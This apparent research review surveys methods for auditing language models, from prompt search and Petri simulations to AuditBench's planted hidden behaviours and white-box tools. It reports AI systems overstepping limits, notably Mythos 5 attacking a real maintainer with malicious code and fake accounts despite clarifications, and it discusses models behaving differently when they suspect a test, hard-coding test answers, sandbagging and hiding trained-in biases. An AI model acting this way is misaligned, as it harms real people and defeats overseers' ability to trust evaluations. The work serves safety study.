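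The prompts are more informative than the rate. One rubric concerned the belief that red makes bulls angry. The investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, without mentioning red, and the model replied that the cape's colour stimulates the bull's instinct to attack. This suggests the model may repeat a misconception when a question only touches on it. Asking directly and indirectly about many misconceptions would test that. Another prompt was a first-person story about being bitten by a vampire, and the model continued the story. Under the rubric, this counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, though most readers would call it fiction. The same model was both target and judge, so some of its errors may have gone unnoticed.

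### From one prompt to a rate

Suppose an investigator finds a prompt that produces some behaviour 90% of the time in each of two models, and each model answers 100 million prompts a day. In the first model, one ordinary prompt in 1,000 has this effect, so the behaviour occurs about 90,000 times a day. In the second, one in 10 million does, so it occurs about nine times a day. The search gives the same result for both. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably not distinguish them either, because it would miss the behaviour 41% of the time in the first model and almost always in the second.

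An investigator can still help estimate the rate if the calculation allows for how unusual its prompts are. When β1 and β2 are both 1, the quantity that Li and colleagues maximise can't exceed the logarithm of the probability of the reply when prompts are drawn from p(x). In the example with two prompts, that probability is 5.9 in a million. An investigator that always wrote the command would give an estimate of 0.9 in a million, one that always wrote the question would give 5, and one that chose between them according to Bayes' rule would give exactly 5.9. A poor investigator makes the estimate too low but never too high. The estimate also depends on p(x), which reflects the text to which the model assigns high probability and may differ from what users type.

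In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, the non-profit research lab Transluce trains investigators by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts. Its "propensity bound" is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies match a description of a behaviour. The lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises the work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the probability that each query in a sample produces the behaviour. They use the largest probabilities to forecast what will happen over far more queries than they tested.

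Picking the best prompt and reporting its success rate from the same trials also tends to overstate how often it works. If 100 prompts each work 10% of the time and a researcher tries each one ten times, there is a 72% chance that at least one will work four or more times. Testing the chosen prompt again on fresh samples removes this error.

Even when the events are real, their measured rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, the company's model, broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found only the same four, or one in 120 million. Most of the additional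 transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to do anything similar, so the second rate is a poor measure of how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity.

### Petri's simulated conversations

Single prompts can't show how a model behaves during a long task. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates whole conversations. A researcher briefly describes a scenario, and an auditor model then writes the target model's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target calls. The target may therefore appear to send an email or run a program without actually doing so.

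The auditor can also roll a conversation back and branch from an earlier point (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). If the target refuses, the auditor can return to the previous turn and try something else, which makes Petri a form of search. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

Anthropic audits its models in much the same way. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The investigator can write the beginning of the target's reply, but the result is then weaker evidence of what the target would do unaided.

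Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, generates many scenarios for one behaviour and reports an elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. A model that scores 6 in every conversation has a rate of 0%, while one that scores 7 in one conversation and 1 in three others has a rate of 25%. The rate applies only to the generated scenarios, which may be quite unlike ordinary use.

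Comparisons between models can also mislead, because an auditor may find the most effective version of a scenario for one model and miss it for another. Anthropic gives this as a possible reason for differences in its own results in a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog. The post adds that a striking transcript matters for real use only if a similar situation could arise there and the model would behave the same way. Nobody knows how much an audit of an ordinary model has missed, which is one reason to test these tools on planted behaviours, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does.

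### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

Once a behaviour has appeared, researchers can look for its cause by replaying the conversation with something changed. The most detailed example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how its cybersecurity tests led to attacks on real people in July 2026. The most serious attack involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, whose task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

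Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". It might therefore have attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation as follows:

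1. Stop the original run just before the model submits the malicious code.
2. Have the model summarise its work so far, as models routinely do when a task outgrows their memory.
3. Replace misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then add up to 16 clarifications.
4. Resume the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with Petri simulating the internet. Separately, ask the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

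The clarifications said, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the protected data. For each model, the researchers did 25 runs with no clarifications and 25 runs at each even number of clarifications from 2 to 16, choosing the clarifications at random.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "do not attack", which also told the model to undo what it had already done, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

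If a factual mistake had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. Mythos 5 could report that the maintainer was real, but in these runs that information didn't stop it, much as a probe can read information that a model doesn't use. It is less clear why the last edit worked. The clarifications had already said that the maintainer was out of scope, so the new section added little factual information. But it also gave a direct instruction, had a prominent heading and came at the end of the summary, and the experiment didn't test these features separately.

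The replay also started with the attack under way. Even the version with all 16 clarifications listed further steps of the attack among the model's plans. Mythos 5 may have been continuing a plan it would not have started if it had known the same facts from the beginning. Deleting the plan and keeping the clarifications would test this.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 justified its answers when they asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited as evidence an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although human programmers use such files too. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, which was the actual year.

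In the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. Another model reviewed the new evidence in those runs and found that it suggested the maintainer was real in 18 and simulated in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They had no access to the training process, so the replay is better evidence for their description of the behaviour than for their explanation of its cause.

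Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack while saying it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (all from Anthropic) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The gap was slight or absent in the other models.

Changing random sets of facts can show which ones matter if the behaviour varies enough. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues estimate the effects of 12 features of a model's situation with a statistical model of this general kind, in which each feature raises or lowers the odds of the behaviour. A feature that cuts the odds to a third would reduce a rate of 50% to 25% and a rate of 10% to about 4%. Mythos 5 attacked so consistently that there was almost no variation for such a statistical model to explain.

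### Whether models behave differently when they suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks in Petri to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
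|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of space for text.

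A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. If it thinks the internet is simulated, it may attack more freely. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%. If a model suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often.

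The low rates for the newer models could therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training. A replay could help here too, if researchers removed whatever detail prompted the suspicion and checked whether the attacks returned.

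Counting how often a model mentions a test may miss much of the problem. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, it answered 45% of the time that the task was testing alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended. The question may have prompted some of these answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios such as those about resisting shutdown, where a reliable result is most important.

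Bad behaviour can also do harm when the model suspects it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated, but they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, even though that traffic was real use. They recommend treating an attack as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the target as simulated.

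A better score on a test can also fail to carry over for a reason unrelated to suspicion. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models then did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on a rather different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

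## Prompt search and white-box tools on models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other people who don't know what it is try to find it. Planted trojans are used in much the same way to test interpretability methods on image models. In a game Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, and three of the four teams found it.

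Human auditors can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a language model agent that could play it. The agent could chat with the model being audited, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Access to the training data and the interpretability tools was key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, and we can't tell from one model which tools would work on others.

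*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a blind auditing game in January 2026 in which a human working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs were easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### The AuditBench models

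Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to compare auditing tools on many models. The main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are obvious, while others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain conversations.

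The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations meant to show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 9% for models trained on demonstrations and 51% for those trained on documents. To lower these rates, they had another model try to extract confessions, then rewrote the replies to remove any admission. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the rewritten replies. A stronger method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. In the first release, KTO cut the rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining fourteen behaviours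 with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most tests it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because one correct guess is enough even if the other nine are wrong. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 per target model. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

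The audits also revealed an unintended behaviour. Some KTO models finished their reply and then wrote the user's next message, because an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining ones were false alarms.

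### Finding favouritism towards Anthropic researchers

One behaviour, called Contextual Optimism, is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An investigator that chats as an ordinary user therefore sees nothing odd. The successful audits used a tool called user sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of the conversation:

1. A helper model writes many varied openings to a conversation.
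2. For each opening, the target writes what the user might say next.
3. Some of these invented users introduce themselves as Anthropic researchers, which gives the investigator something to test.
4. The investigator sends messages as users from Anthropic and from other AI companies.
5. The target praises the Anthropic users and responds normally to the rest, and the investigator reports the favouritism.

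With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations. Both models had also been trained with SFT not to confess. Plain chat rarely found the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools (those that read or change the model's internals) helped. Steps 4 and 5 matter because the invented users alone show only that the model associates its conversations with Anthropic, while the comparison between companies could have given the opposite result.

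User sampling depends on traces that training leaves in the model. The conversations that demonstrated this behaviour were full of Anthropic researchers, and the model reproduced such users even though it had been trained to predict only the assistant's replies, not the users' messages. User sampling might find much less evidence of a bias that arose by accident from data in which such users were rare.

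A white-box tool did help with another behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On the model trained on documents with SFT, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some of the features the SAE listed concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy. This result may slightly overstate how well the SAE works, because the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one. Two of the tools that write many prompts found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

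### Results across all the models

Besides user sampling, Sheshadri and colleagues tested text completion, in which the target continues raw text with no chat format, and prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the target's reply. In one version of each of the three methods, the investigator writes its own inputs. In the other, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, following any hint the investigator gives, and the investigator sees all the results.

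| Extra tool | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three helper tools did much better than plain chat, but their order is less certain. Each behaviour accounts for 64 of a tool's 896 runs, so it could change the tool's score by up to 7 percentage points, enough to produce the gap between 58.0% and 53.2%.

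Petri, which simulates whole conversations, supplied 50 transcripts for each target, generated from its standard scenarios. These mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations, which few AuditBench behaviours resemble. The transcripts helped the investigator recognise some behaviours but made it worse at recognising others. It recognised a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using plain chat, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using plain chat.

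The white-box tools included the SAE and the logit lens, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It takes that layer's activations x and computes

scores = W·x

where W is the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to give every possible next token a score. Suppose x is (2, 1), and the rows of W for "tax" and "law" are (1, 0) and (0, 3). The scores are then 2 and 3, so the lens ranks "law" higher. If "law" keeps appearing in conversations about something else, it may be a clue. On AuditBench, neither the logit lens nor the SAE helped much with any type of target.

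Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better. So did a form of steering that pushed the target towards how it responds when someone has prefilled the start of a confession. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering, which adds the difference between activations on an honest and a dishonest reply, did worse than using no extra tool. It often made the targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up on these false admissions.

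### Prompt search against fixed prompts

The three helper tools count as adversarial search because they sample inputs until one produces a revealing output. Unlike in most of the searches in earlier sections, nobody has chosen that output in advance. The investigator is only looking for something unusual, and it narrows the search with hints as it learns more. Plain chat is a small search of the same kind, and Petri runs a larger one, although here it had finished before the investigator started. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles don't search over inputs. Steering changes the activations while the investigator writes the prompts as usual.

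The comparison between search and white-box tools is less even than the table suggests. Each call to a helper tool could run the target on up to 100 new inputs chosen to follow a hint, while the three tools that read activations used the same 50 general prompts every time. If a behaviour appears only when the user mentions Anthropic, the features connected with it may be inactive on those prompts. Running the SAE on the helper's inputs would show how much of the difference comes from the inputs and how much from the tool.

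### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

A tool can also produce good evidence that the investigator fails to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they collected each tool's output without running an audit. In one test, a model read the whole output and made ten guesses. In another, a model that knew the answer judged whether individual pieces of output pointed towards it. Knowing the answer makes evidence much easier to spot, so good results on the second test don't mean an investigator could have used the tool.

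In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had text completion but no helper, it never used text completion. In models trained on documents, the version with a helper reliably uncovered behaviours that the investigator found only about 15% of the time without one. Both versions had the same access to the target, so the gain from the helper came from trying more inputs and more varied ones.

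Tools could also distract the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many messages as those with plain chat. In half of the runs with summaries, investigators used their messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators with plain chat almost never raised.

In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote code that passed a problem's tests by storing the expected answers. The SAE listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. A stronger investigator might well avoid such errors, so the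 gap measured with Haiku 4.5 may be larger than it would be with the best current models.

### How planting changes the ranking

The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With text completion and a helper, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with SFT, and 82.6% on models trained on documents with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and the four types of target have equal numbers of models, so it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on demonstrations. On models trained on demonstrations with KTO, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

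Text completion suits models trained on documents because they learned the behaviour by predicting raw text about PRISM-4, and the tool prompts them to write more raw text. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered trojan triggers from memorised training data in a similar way. The method is useful for catching behaviours planted through documents, but training data won't usually include thousands of documents describing a natural flaw.

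The success of white-box tools also depended on how the target was trained. On models trained on documents with SFT, the five tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. Honesty steering was 11 points below plain chat on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models trained on demonstrations with SFT, white-box tools and plain chat were nearly equal (34.4% and 33.5%). With KTO, the white-box average was between 3 and 4 points below plain chat for both document-trained and demonstration-trained models.

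Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Model organisms are models with planted behaviours. The researchers trained small ones, with about a billion parameters, to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a model might be easier to interpret just because it showed its behaviour more often.

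Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on these models, but only 16.3% of the time on students, which were models of a different design that had learned the behaviour from the first models' replies. For students, the rate was 28.9% when their teachers had learned the behaviour from demonstrations, 21.7% when they had learned it from synthetic documents, and 5.6% when they had learned it through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers added the behaviour to the data for a model's original DPO training, as might happen by accident in a real model, the rate was 10.8%.

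Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data usually used to plant hidden behaviours is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a recognisable mark in the activations. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary replies may not pick up that mark. If so, benchmarks like AuditBench could make white-box tools look more effective than they would be on natural behaviours. But the study didn't test prompt search, so it doesn't show whether prompt search would lose as much effectiveness. It also covered only harmless behaviours in very small models.

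Making a model with a planted behaviour more natural doesn't always make it harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, about patients' sex, age and race. All three white-box tools they tried improved on prompting alone for the race bias, but steering made audits of the age bias worse by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

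Much of the difference seems to come from how often the bias appears in a model's written reasoning. The more often it appeared, the better prompting alone worked (correlation 0.79). A white-box tool adds little when the reasoning already reveals the bias. Otherwise it may help, but only if it can identify that particular bias.

The ranking can even reverse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that white-box methods were better than black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, at detecting the harder cases of models deliberately underperforming on tests. So AuditBench's ranking is good evidence about its own models, but not about auditing in general.

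### Natural behaviours and counterfactual edits

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Natural behaviours come without a known answer, so the researchers asked whether a tool helps predict what will happen when someone edits the prompt. They built the test as follows:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and take 30 replies to each.
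2. Have another model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in several ways and count how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Turn the results into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. A claim is true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less.

In one example, a function called randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B often gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

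A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how likely each claim was to be true. It always saw the conversation, and in some tests it could also use activation oracles, an SAE or a tool that describes activations in words. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of these tools made a statistically significant difference. They changed the chance that Opus rated a random true claim above a random false one by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the tool and its settings. The result was similar for a second target model and for two other predictors, so a weak predictor doesn't explain it.

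Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tool do better on planted behaviours. Training on a narrow set of examples often makes a concept active in unrelated conversations. For example, an auditor can find a model's secret word by looking for a concept that appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In the randomNum example, by contrast, the misleading names are already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The descriptions in words stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

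The test doesn't score prompt search. Opus wasn't allowed to edit the prompt or change the activations, because trying the edit would have given it the answer. The researchers used prompt edits to establish the correct answers, at a cost of one or two dollars per investigation. They also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, where edits work best. An auditor who wants to know whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test may have no clean edit to try, and would have more reason to look inside the model.

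Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators had trouble thinking of the right explanation, while Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is usually the easy part. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a white-box tool had suggested a cause, and described only the behaviour to older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The two results are compatible because the Claude models were told which behaviour to explain, while AuditBench's investigator first had to discover that a behaviour existed, which is the step where prompt search is most useful.

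### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

If an auditor already suspects a behaviour, it may be possible to test for it without finding a prompt that triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November 2026, train the model on a few hundred open examples of the behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. Their idea is that a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context needs less change to show it everywhere. They compute

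recovered share = (score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If training 5% of the weights gives a score of 40 and training all of them gives 50, the recovered share is 0.8. The choice of p matters. With too few weights no model learns the behaviour, and with too many every model does.

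The researchers trained five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told in its instructions that nobody would review its replies, and the other never did. Ten attacks that used prefilling or unusual personas produced the behaviour about equally often in both. Training 5% of the weights distinguished the two models in all five pairs. The researchers also trained each of the five misbehaving models on examples of all five behaviours. Four learned their own behaviour readily and the other behaviours much less readily. The fifth, which left long tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour, so difficulty learning a behaviour doesn't show that it is absent.

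Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from a Qwen version of AuditBench. These had been trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, the combination that was hardest to audit in the Llama version. Training 10% to 20% of the weights separated all seven from ordinary Qwen3 14B, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that disliked AI regulation, for instance, the examples showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and arguing for releasing new models quickly. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly. Ordinary Qwen also lacks the other training these models received, which might affect how quickly they learn. Comparing each model with AuditBench models that have a different behaviour would be a stricter test.

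For natural behaviours, they used the results of a large prompt search by Transluce. That search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The agreement with the search is encouraging, but ordinary safety training probably discourages anger and drug advice more strongly than false claims about code, so the model might be slower to learn those two whether or not it has a hidden tendency towards them.

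The method's rates of false alarms and misses are still unknown, and nobody has compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. It also needs examples of each behaviour it tests for, whereas AuditBench's investigator starts without knowing what to look for. The method doesn't reveal when the behaviour occurs, so an auditor who learned that a model probably favours some users would still have to search for prompts to find out which users.
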